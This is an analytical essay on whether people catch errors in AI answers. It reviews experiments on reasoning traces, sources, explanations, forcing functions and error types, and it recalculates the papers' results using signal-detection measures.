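Checking saves time on average only if p × q × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that checking catches an error, L is the time saved by catching it, and c is the time checking takes. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, reading the reasons catches 40% of the errors, and each uncaught error wastes an hour. Before counting the time spent checking, the reader saves an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × 60 minutes, or 1.2 minutes per answer. If reading the reasons properly takes two minutes, the reader saves time by not doing it.

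False alarms make checking less worthwhile. If the reader also doubts 10% of the correct answers and spends ten minutes looking up each of those, false alarms take up an average of 0.95 minutes per answer. That leaves 15 seconds for the check itself.

Looking up the answer can be worthwhile even when reading the reasons isn't. If a look-up also takes two minutes but catches 95% of errors, it saves 2.85 minutes on average. A lay reader might therefore do better to skip the reasons and check a reliable source.

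Not checking is reasonable when any check good enough to catch the error would take more time than it would be expected to save. Almost no check is worthwhile for a film recommendation. But suppose a mistake about the dose of a medicine would be as bad as losing a week, or 10,080 minutes. Even if only 1% of answers are wrong and a check catches 40% of errors, it's worth spending up to 40 minutes on it. Skipping a quick look-up would then be negligent, provided the reader could be expected to know what was at stake. An accountant who copies an unchecked answer into a client's tax return is negligent for the same reason. She saves her own time but risks the client's money, so she will check too little if she counts only her own losses.

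The hardest quantity to estimate is usually p. A reader may know that a chatbot has been right about recipes and travel, but that is little evidence of how often it is wrong about her lease. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls it a fallacy of composition to infer broad competence from success at a narrow task. A person who is good at one task often has abilities that carry over to others, but an AI may not. Someone who makes this mistake could weigh the effort of checking against its benefits sensibly and still check too little.

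The formula also shows how an experiment can misrepresent ordinary use. With the same values of q and L, a check is worth spending up to 12 minutes on if half the answers are wrong, but only 14 seconds if 1% are. Participants in an experiment with many errors therefore have much more reason to check, if they realise how common the errors are. As models improve, skipping the check becomes reasonable for more everyday questions, though checking can still be justified if a wrong answer would cause a serious enough loss.

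### Why people miss rare errors

Even people who do check may miss more errors when errors are rare. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), as described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

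Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, so half of the cases they saw showed cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the later session. They may also have been more careful in that session for other reasons, such as knowing that it was a test.

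The effect seems to come from a change in how readily people report a target rather than in how well they can distinguish one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets (d′) didn't change reliably. Shifts tended to be larger in small studies, so the true shift may be smaller than the average. According to a leading theory, people also give up searching sooner.

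The hypothetical reader Vera shows what this could mean for AI answers. She normally flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Suppose she gets used to a reliable model and raises her threshold for suspicion by one standard deviation. Her d′ is still 2.12, but she now flags only 44% of wrong answers and about 1% of right ones. If the model's error rate has also fallen from 5% to 2%, she accepts about 11 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers, up from 10, even though the model makes fewer than half as many errors. She wastes much less time, though, because she wrongly flags about 11 right answers instead of 95.

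This example assumes that rare errors affect readers of AI answers as they affect people searching images, which none of these studies tested. Chatbot users' threshold may shift less because they seldom get immediate feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because this showed them how rare the targets were. *How one block of trials influences the next*, which used images of skin lesions, found the usual effect only with feedback. But chatbot users can still learn that a model's errors are rare, either from its reputation or from many answers that turned out to be right.

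Researchers also disagree about how hard the low-prevalence effect is to prevent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, attributed many misses to hasty responses and found far fewer misses when people could correct themselves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead blamed lapses of attention. If haste or inattention is the main cause, a second look might catch many of the errors a reader missed at first.

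Most experiments on AI answers include far more errors than people meet in ordinary use, so the results may overstate how alert users normally are. But this depends on whether participants noticed the errors. Shaw and Nave's participants saw only seven puzzles, mostly without feedback, and wrong advice didn't lower their confidence, so many of them may have been no more alert than usual. Several other experiments asked people to judge whether answers were correct, which probably makes people more alert whatever the error rate.

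### Making people think first

Some systems try to make users check by interrupting them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. An AI system can make users wait for its advice or commit to their own answer before seeing it. Committing to an answer gives users a position to defend, as participants had in the experiments on arguments, so they have more reason to examine AI reasoning that contradicts it.

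Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that these interventions, called cognitive forcing functions, made people accept fewer wrong AI suggestions than explanations alone did. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also accepted fewer correct suggestions. This looks at least partly like a general increase in suspicion. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, by contrast, reward and feedback led people to reject less of the correct advice. Participants in the Buçinca study also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company would find it hard to keep such a design in a product that people can stop using.

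Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The interventions were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help. The paper also reports that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution.

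Forcing also makes people spend time thinking about every question, whether or not it's worthwhile. In the earlier example, checking saved 1.2 minutes per answer. If a system made the reader spend two minutes on her own answer first, and this helped her catch the same 40% of errors, she would spend 200 minutes on 100 questions to save 120. If each error lost her ten hours instead of one, the same 200 minutes would save 1,200. If she were asked about a film detail she had never seen, she could only guess when answering first.

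## Whether seeing the reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

Getting people to check answers more helps only if they can tell right ones from wrong ones. If an AI's reasoning helps them do this, people who see it should do better than people who see only the answer. Three experiments compared these two groups. Two of them report separately how often people accepted right answers and wrong answers, which is enough to calculate d′.

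### Hard science problems

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person saw eight problems with answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of four other groups of 25 also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of it, an after-the-fact argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

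| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

(Accepting an answer is the opposite of flagging it, so d′ is z of the first percentage minus z of the second. For the trace, that is 0.67 − 0.10.)

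All five groups did badly. People who saw only the answer judged 53% of answers correctly, and the two best groups judged about 60% correctly, while guessing at random would get 50%. In the laziness experiments, people who judged their own disguised arguments had a d′ of about 0.65, on much easier problems.

People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. If the trace had only made them more trusting, leaving their d′ at 0.16, they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong answers, not 54%. This result doesn't fit Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The description fits the one-sided argument a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4 points, but acceptance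 of right answers rose by 14.

The paper also states that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But its figures show a decrease, from 47% with the answer only to 42% with the trace and 44% with the one-sided argument. False trust was lowest, at 41%, with arguments on both sides. The paper calls this the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the trace did just as well by d′, a measure of that ability.

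Seeing the trace still didn't help people catch wrong answers. They rejected 46% of wrong answers with or without it, and the only benefit was that they rejected fewer right answers.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so two groups have to differ by 13 or 14 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Only the increases in acceptance of right answers with the trace and with the one-sided argument reach that size, and they barely do. The difference needed is probably larger, because each person contributed four judgments to each percentage, and someone who trusts one answer is likely to trust the others. The 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with arguments on both sides is well within the range of chance. So are all the differences in d′, which would have to be about 0.5 before chance became unlikely. Half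 of the judgments were also about the same four problems, so one unusually good or bad explanation could have shifted a group's results.

### What arguments on both sides look like

One of the problems shows why arguments against an answer may be hard to use. It asked for the value of this integral:

∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2

R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The function x² cos x has the same value at x and at −x, and the fractions 1/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) add up to 1. Pairing each x with −x therefore removes the fraction and leaves the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2. Integration by parts turns this into π²/4 minus twice the integral of x sin x over the same range, and that integral equals 1.

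The second model objected that calculating that last integral as −1 would give π²/4 + 2, one of the other options. That is true, but R1 hadn't made this mistake. The objection lists ways a solution could go wrong, and a reader who can't do the integral doesn't know whether any of them apply. The second model wrote reasons against every answer, right or wrong, so the existence of an objection was no evidence either way.

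### Who benefited from the reasoning

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how many of the AI's answers they then judged correctly.

| Shown with the problem | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 64% | 62% | 59% |
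| Summary of the trace | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Argument for the answer | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who said they knew the solution did well without seeing any reasoning. They had to give their own answer before seeing R1's, so they could compare the two.

The last column is closest to a lay reader's situation. People in this group did no better than chance without reasoning. They did best with the trace, and the one-sided argument hardly helped. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for this group because people accepted fewer wrong answers with them than with the summary. But people in this group were slightly more accurate with the trace than with two-sided arguments, and their false trust was slightly lower (44% compared with 46%). The paper doesn't give the number of judgments behind each figure, and some numbers must be small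 (8 correct out of 13 would give the 62% in the first column), so the table provides hints at most.

After each judgment, participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, although a different model had written them, and for only 57% of R1's actual traces.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was some evidence against the answer. R1's traces may have been harder to follow when its answers were wrong, which would also explain how traces helped people recognise right answers, but nobody tested this. Some participants may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

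People can do much better when the reasoning is easy enough for them to follow. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested 50 people recruited in university classes. The study used GPT-5's reasoning on easier problems, including school arithmetic, and planted a single error in some of the explanations, which were about four steps long. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, people identified the exact faulty step 95% of the time and reported an error in 8% of the explanations that had none, which gives a d′ of about 3.1.

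People did worse with the most popular format (the favourite of 26%), in which the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. Participants found the faulty step 57% of the time and saw an error in 19% of sound explanations, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. Each format received at most 50 judgments, so the difference in false alarms may be only two people compared with five. These participants were also looking for a faulty step, which is a different task from deciding whether to believe an answer.

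### Factual questions with explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues used questions that anyone could understand, such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. In their main experiment, 308 Americans answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of the answers were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included links to three sources, in every combination. Participants weren't allowed to search the web.

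| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues used only questions that most people get wrong, so the assistant's wrong answers tended to match what participants already believed. The differences between rows are more informative than the d′ values themselves, which would be higher for ordinary questions.

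Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 5. When people already had sources, it raised agreement with right answers by 7 points and with wrong answers by 9. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both kinds of answer. This is consistent with the changes in d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance, so the explanations mainly made people more willing to agree.

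Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When there were no sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 out of 7, and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51. Either the wrong answers came with equally good reasons, or people couldn't see what was wrong with those reasons.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations did contradict themselves, a flaw that anyone could have found. One was the explanation about Brazil. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third supported the claim that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but then listed the echidna as a second one.

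When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, people gave the right answer 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. If the questions were otherwise equally hard, the contradiction changed the answers of about one in six people who would have agreed with the assistant. About 70% still gave the wrong answer, even though they could see the evidence against it. People were right 27% of the time with no explanation, so a contradictory explanation mostly just failed to persuade them.

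This comparison is weaker than the others because the contradictions weren't part of the experimental design. They happened to occur on three questions, and people might have done better on those questions anyway. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

### Sources that people didn't open

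Adding sources to a bare answer raised d′ from −0.33 to 0.15, the clearest improvement in the experiment. With sources, people agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened one in only 26% of the cases where they could.

When people opened a source, they agreed with 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.57. When they had sources but didn't open them, they agreed with 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. Reading the sources probably explains part of this difference, but people who open sources may also be more careful, or may already doubt the answer. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question if they opened a source and 1.1 minutes if they didn't.

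Even people who opened a source agreed with wrong answers almost two thirds of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. They may have misread the page, opened the least useful of the three links or trusted the assistant over the source.

An explanation may also discourage people from opening sources. They did so 28% of the time when there was no explanation and 24% of the time when there was one, though this difference could be due to chance.

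Asking ChatGPT for more reasons also had little effect on people's answers. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT, then went through them again using follow-up requests such as "Explain step by step" or "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right, and in two of those ChatGPT had corrected itself. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

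Whether an assistant should give sources alone or add an explanation depends on how often it is right. In this experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, people with sources alone got 53% of the questions right and people with both got 52%. If people agreed with right and wrong answers at the same rates but the assistant was right 95% of the time, they would get 71% right with sources alone and 77% with both. Adding an explanation would improve accuracy if the assistant were right more than about 57% of the time, because the extra agreement with right answers would then outweigh the extra agreement with wrong ones. A company with an accurate model therefore has a reason to show explanations even if they make its mistakes harder to catch.

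### Law-school reasoning problems

The third experiment measured how well people solved problems with an AI's help. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In one problem, participants had to pick which of five statements most resembles Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. They had to consult an AI at least once per problem and could ask it as many questions as they liked before answering. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI would get half of them wrong.

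| Shown by the AI | Model | Score out of 10 | Own estimate of score | Trust out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | GPT-5 | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | GPT-5 | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer | gpt-oss-20b | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The paper doesn't report separately how people did when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so there is no way to calculate d′. But the scores do set a minimum for how many wrong answers people overcame. Someone who copied the AI every time would score 5. To average 6.18, people in the first group must have solved at least 1.18 of the five problems that the AI got wrong, or 24%. The minimum is 22% for the summary group and 9% for the full-trace group. The true shares are higher if people also rejected some of the AI's right answers. (All this assumes that the models gave the same answers in the chats as they did when the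 researchers selected the problems.)

The fairest comparison is between the first two groups, because both used GPT-5. The summary raised trust but did not detectably change the score. The summary group took 59 minutes on average and the answer-only group took 43, but the summary group spent part of that time on extra questions about the reasoning.

The full-trace group did clearly worse, but the trace may not be the reason. GPT-5 doesn't show its trace, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that does. gpt-oss-20b got as many problems right as GPT-5, but its mistakes may have been more persuasive or its explanations harder to follow. This group also saw the reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

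Fernandes and colleagues argue that this delay should have helped by giving people a chance to form their own view, and that the trace must have done harm despite it. That is possible, but people may have formed their view from the trace, which would have led them to the same mistake. The experiment can't separate the effects of the trace, the model and the delay.

### How well people judged their own performance

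People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. Every group overestimated its score, by 1.74 points with the answer only, 1.96 with the summary and 2.44 with the full trace. The full-trace group overestimated most because it solved fewer problems. Fernandes and colleagues instead interpret the overestimates as evidence that traces inflate people's confidence in their own performance.

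People's estimates of their scores were also almost unrelated to their actual scores. The correlation was between 0.07 and 0.10 in each group, too low to distinguish from zero.

Their confidence in individual answers was slightly more informative. When comparing a problem she had solved with one she hadn't, a person in the answer-only or summary group was more confident about the solved one 59% of the time, and a person in the full-trace group 56% of the time. Chance would give 50%. If confidence follows bell curves, these rates correspond to a d′ of only 0.2 to 0.3 for telling her own right answers from her wrong ones.

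Fernandes and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The three groups scored 0.29, 0.30 and 0.34, all worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50% confidence. Such overconfidence matters because a reader who is already sure of an answer has little reason to check it.

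The experiment had no group without an AI, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence came from using one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 246 people solved similar problems. Those with a language model scored about 3 points above a reference score for the test but overestimated their results by about 4 points.

Participants' accounts of how they used the AI suggest that many didn't evaluate the reasoning at all. In the full-trace group, about 35% described mostly taking the AI's answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. Another 21% of the full-trace group said they worked out their own answer first and then compared, as did 29% of the summary group. Fernandes and colleagues recommend that assistants ask users for their own reasoning before showing the model's. This is sensible and similar to the forcing functions other researchers have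 tried, but the experiment didn't test it. The closest it came was delaying the answer in the full-trace group, which did worst.

### What the three experiments jointly support

Reasoning in favour of a single answer did not clearly help people catch more wrong answers in any of the experiments. In the science experiment, people rejected 46% of wrong answers when they saw no reasoning and between 42% and 49% when they saw a trace, a summary or a one-sided argument. With the factual questions, explanations lowered the share of wrong answers people rejected from 22% to 17%, or from 32% to 23% when people also saw sources. In the law-school experiment, people who saw reasoning scored no higher than people who didn't.

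Seeing the reasoning more often helped people accept right answers. How useful this is depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a reader accepts right and wrong answers at the rates in the science experiment. She would judge 60% of its answers correctly if she saw only the answers and 74% if she also saw the reasoning. But she would be right 95% of the time if she accepted everything, and 91% of the answers she rejected after reading the reasoning would be right. A real reader would probably reject fewer answers, both right and wrong, if she knew the model was this reliable.

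Agreeing more readily with an AI can do harm when the reader knows something the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict whether candidates would be hired, with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Halfway through, participants began to see a rating of each candidate's personality and learned that the AI didn't have it. They still agreed with the AI 77% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81% when they saw brief reasoning and 82% when they saw long reasoning. The rating improved their accuracy by 18 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, but only by 16 with brief reasoning and 15 with long. The AI's reasoning could be coherent and still lead to the wrong prediction because it didn't take the personality rating into account.

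People did reject more wrong answers when they saw sources, contradictions, or arguments against the answer. The evidence is strongest for sources, because Kim and colleagues assigned them at random and the effect was fairly large. The evidence for contradictions comes from three questions, and the difference for arguments against the answer could be due to chance. All three can give the reader something that conflicts with the answer, which a consistent explanation of a wrong answer doesn't do.

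## Which errors readers notice and which they miss

A reader can notice an error only if she has something to set against it, and where she has to find it depends on the error. Suppose someone asks an AI how much paint she needs for 40 square metres of wall. A good answer would be that a litre covers about 10 square metres and that the walls need two coats, so she should buy 8 litres. The answer could go wrong in at least five ways:

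| Error | Example | What the reader needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The answer recommends two coats, then works out the paint for one | The rest of the answer |
| Slip in a calculation | It divides 80 by 10 and gets 6 | Arithmetic |
| Invented detail | It adds paint for a ceiling that she never mentioned | Her own question |
| False premise | It assumes that a litre covers 20 square metres | Knowledge of paint, or the label on the tin |
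| Missing consideration | It never mentions a second coat | To think of the second coat herself |

A reader who knows nothing about paint can still catch the contradiction, the slip and the invented ceiling. She needs outside information to catch the false premise, but she can at least see which number to look up. If the answer leaves out the second coat, she has no sign that there is anything to look up. Invented details are easy to catch only when they concern something the reader can see. She would need an outside source to catch an invented study or court case, just as she would for a false premise.

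### Flaws in explanations of moral verdicts

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared how often people notice contradictions, invented details and omissions. Each of 800 American online workers saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its reasoning. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

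The researchers took GPT-4V explanations that human reviewers had judged sound and planted one error in some of them. They created omissions by deleting an important sentence and smoothing over the gap. They created contradictions by reversing a claim so that it conflicted with an earlier one. For the third type of error, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

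| Explanation | Flagged as flawed | d′ | Agreement, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |

(Each d′ compares the flagging rate for that kind of error with the 15.5% for sound explanations.)

People missed three in ten contradictions, although they had only one explanation to read and were asked directly whether it contained an error. They missed six in ten omissions, and an explanation with a missing step persuaded them almost as well as a complete one.

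In ordinary conversation, people leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention, and listeners fill them in. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have done the same, so they may have missed an omission because they saw no flaw to report, rather than through carelessness. But a reader who fills in a missing premise may never ask whether it is true.

### The effect of agreeing with the verdict

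Each situation in the experiment had two possible verdicts, one matching the label in the pictures' source dataset and the other its opposite. The label reflects what most annotators thought, so "right" and "wrong" here mean little more than agreeing or disagreeing with the majority.

| Explanation | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
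| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was wrong, people flagged more explanations of every kind, including sound ones. Their d′ was 1.5 for contradictions and 0.6 for omissions, compared with 1.9 and 1.3 when the verdict was right. A wrong verdict seems to have made people more suspicious of the reasoning but no better at judging it. These d′ values are rough, since each group had only about 100 people if the groups were of equal size, and 4% of 100 is four people. It is also debatable whether flagging a "sound" explanation of a wrong verdict is a mistake, because a reader who finds the conclusion of careful reasoning unacceptable probably rejects one of its premises.

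When the verdict seemed right, readers missed 45% of contradictions. This fits Trouche and colleagues' earlier finding that people examine an argument only superficially if they accept its conclusion. It also means that readers are least likely to notice bad reasoning for a wrong answer when they already believed the answer.

Park and colleagues also report that people who agreed more with the verdict flagged fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29). This is weaker evidence, because noticing an error may have lowered people's agreement. People who missed an error in a flawed explanation rated their trust in it 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations, while those who noticed one rated it 1.99.

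People also flagged fewer explanations when the wording was more confident. The researchers rewrote explanations to sound hesitant, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", or confident, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". People flagged 50% of the hesitant explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Their agreement and trust stayed about the same, whereas in Sun and colleagues' experiment a single confident sentence raised both acceptance and trust.

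Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people worse at detecting errors. But the three percentages are close to the average for all the explanations (48%) and well below the average for the flawed ones (58%), so they appear to include the sound explanations. If so, confident wording may just have made people less likely to flag any explanation, whether sound or flawed.

### How common omissions are

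To find out which errors AI models make without tampering, Park and colleagues asked six models to explain their verdicts on 200 situations and had GPT-5.2 classify the errors. Omissions were the most common error for every model. Park and colleagues report omissions in 56–68% of the explanations, but in a smaller check only 23% of GPT-5.2's own explanations contained any error, so 56–68% may instead be the share of errors that were omissions.

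Even the 23% may be too high. With the same instructions, the AI judge also flagged 20% of explanations known to be sound, so most of the errors it found in GPT-5.2's explanations could be false alarms. A human review of a sample showed 92% agreement, which is some evidence against this. When reviewers checked the sound explanations, they disagreed most about omissions. Every explanation leaves something out, and which gaps count as errors is a matter of judgment. There is therefore better evidence that omissions are hard to notice than that they are common.

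AI judges also had trouble with omissions, but they improved when they were told what to look for. When the researchers gave a judge the same general question as the human participants, it caught 31% of omissions and flagged 20% of sound explanations, a d′ of 0.35. When they added definitions of the three kinds of error, it caught 79% without flagging more sound explanations, and its d′ rose to 1.65. When they told it to check specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% but flagged half of the sound explanations, and its d′ fell to about 1.3. The experiment didn't test whether people would also catch more omissions if they asked themselves what an explanation leaves out. They might, but they might also start seeing gaps in sound explanations.

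### Why short worked solutions are the easy case

Readers do much better with short solutions to simple problems, as in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. The rates at which students located the planted errors there, 95% with plain steps and 57% with a plan, stand for only 21 of 22 and 12 of 21 judgments. They leave out students who noticed no error, or who noticed one but couldn't say where it was. The format made almost no difference to whether students noticed that something was wrong:

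| Format | Noticed an error | Located it, if they named a step | Flagged a sound solution | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 92% | 95% | 8% | 22% |
| Series of sub-questions | 92% | 90% | 21% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 96% | 57% | 19% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 96% | 52% | 17% | 14% |

If noticing an error counts as a hit, d′ is 2.8 for plain steps and 2.6 for plans. The values of 3.1 and 1.0 in the previous section count only errors that students located, so they exaggerate the difference for someone who just wants to know whether to trust an answer. Locating the error matters more to someone who wants to correct the answer. Plans may make errors harder to locate because the same idea appears in both the plan and the solution, and the reader has to decide which one to mark as wrong.

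The solutions were short, and other features of the experiment also made the errors unusually easy to notice. Lim and colleagues kept only 27 of their 140 original problems, all of which GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, so the hardest problems were dropped. Each planted error was either a miscalculation or a claim that contradicted the problem or an earlier step, and the factual questions came with the passages needed to answer them. Students could therefore find every error using only the information on the screen, and they knew to look for one. No solution left out an important consideration or relied on a false fact that only an expert would recognise.

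Readers have more trouble catching errors in the text when the reasoning is harder to follow. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, professionals accepted about half or more of the conclusions that contradicted the analysis above them.

### Displays that make reasoning easier to check

If readers miss visible errors because they lose track of the steps, a clearer display should help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, with 125 undergraduates and school mathematics problems. One problem asked for the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The room measures 5 feet by 10, so the answer is 50. The researchers planted nine kinds of error, including wrong unit conversions, miscopied numbers, missing steps and contradictions.

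Some students read the solution as ordinary text. Others saw the same steps in one of three interactive displays: text that appeared one step at a time, lines of simple program code, or a diagram that linked each number to the ones it came from. All three displays kept the problem and a summary of its figures in view and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Errors located | Seconds per solution |
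|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each student judged nine flawed solutions and one sound one. Somebody who called all ten wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups, so the first column can't show whether the displays made students more discerning or just more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and suspicion alone wouldn't tell a student which one to name. The displays therefore probably helped, although the experiment can't show which of their features did so. (The paper reports an identical test statistic for accuracy, location and time, so at least two of the three are probably misprints.)

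Ordinary text did worst in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, whereas plain steps did well in the one by Lim and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning on the screen, while Lim and colleagues changed the instructions to GPT-5 and so changed the reasoning itself.

A test with a model's own mistakes had less encouraging results. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write solutions that gave the goal, assumptions and result of every step. Readers could click on any part of a solution to see which other parts it depended on. Of the 80 online participants, 37 saw these solutions and 43 saw ordinary ones. Each participant judged two right answers and two wrong ones, again to school mathematics problems.

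People rated the new format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary solutions, but they correctly judged 62% of its answers, compared with 68% for ordinary solutions, a difference that chance could explain. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary solutions.

The paper doesn't report hit rates, but these numbers put limits on them. If all 13 people who caught an error in the group with the new format caught both, the group rejected 26 of 74 wrong answers, or 35%. Even if the group accepted every right answer, it must have rejected at least 24% of the wrong ones to reach its overall accuracy of 62%. Its hit rate was therefore between 24% and 35%. The same reasoning gives a hit rate between 36% and 56% for the group with ordinary solutions.

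Both ranges are far below the 92% or more that Lim and colleagues found, although the two studies used school mathematics. One likely reason is that a planted error disrupts a solution that was otherwise right, while a model's misinterpretation of a problem can carry through every step. Llama also solves about 95% of these problems, so its wrong answers come from the few that are hard for it, which may be hard for people too. Schröppel also recruited participants online, while Lim and colleagues recruited students in class. The new solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, which may have cancelled out any benefit from their structure.

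### False details that people know to be false

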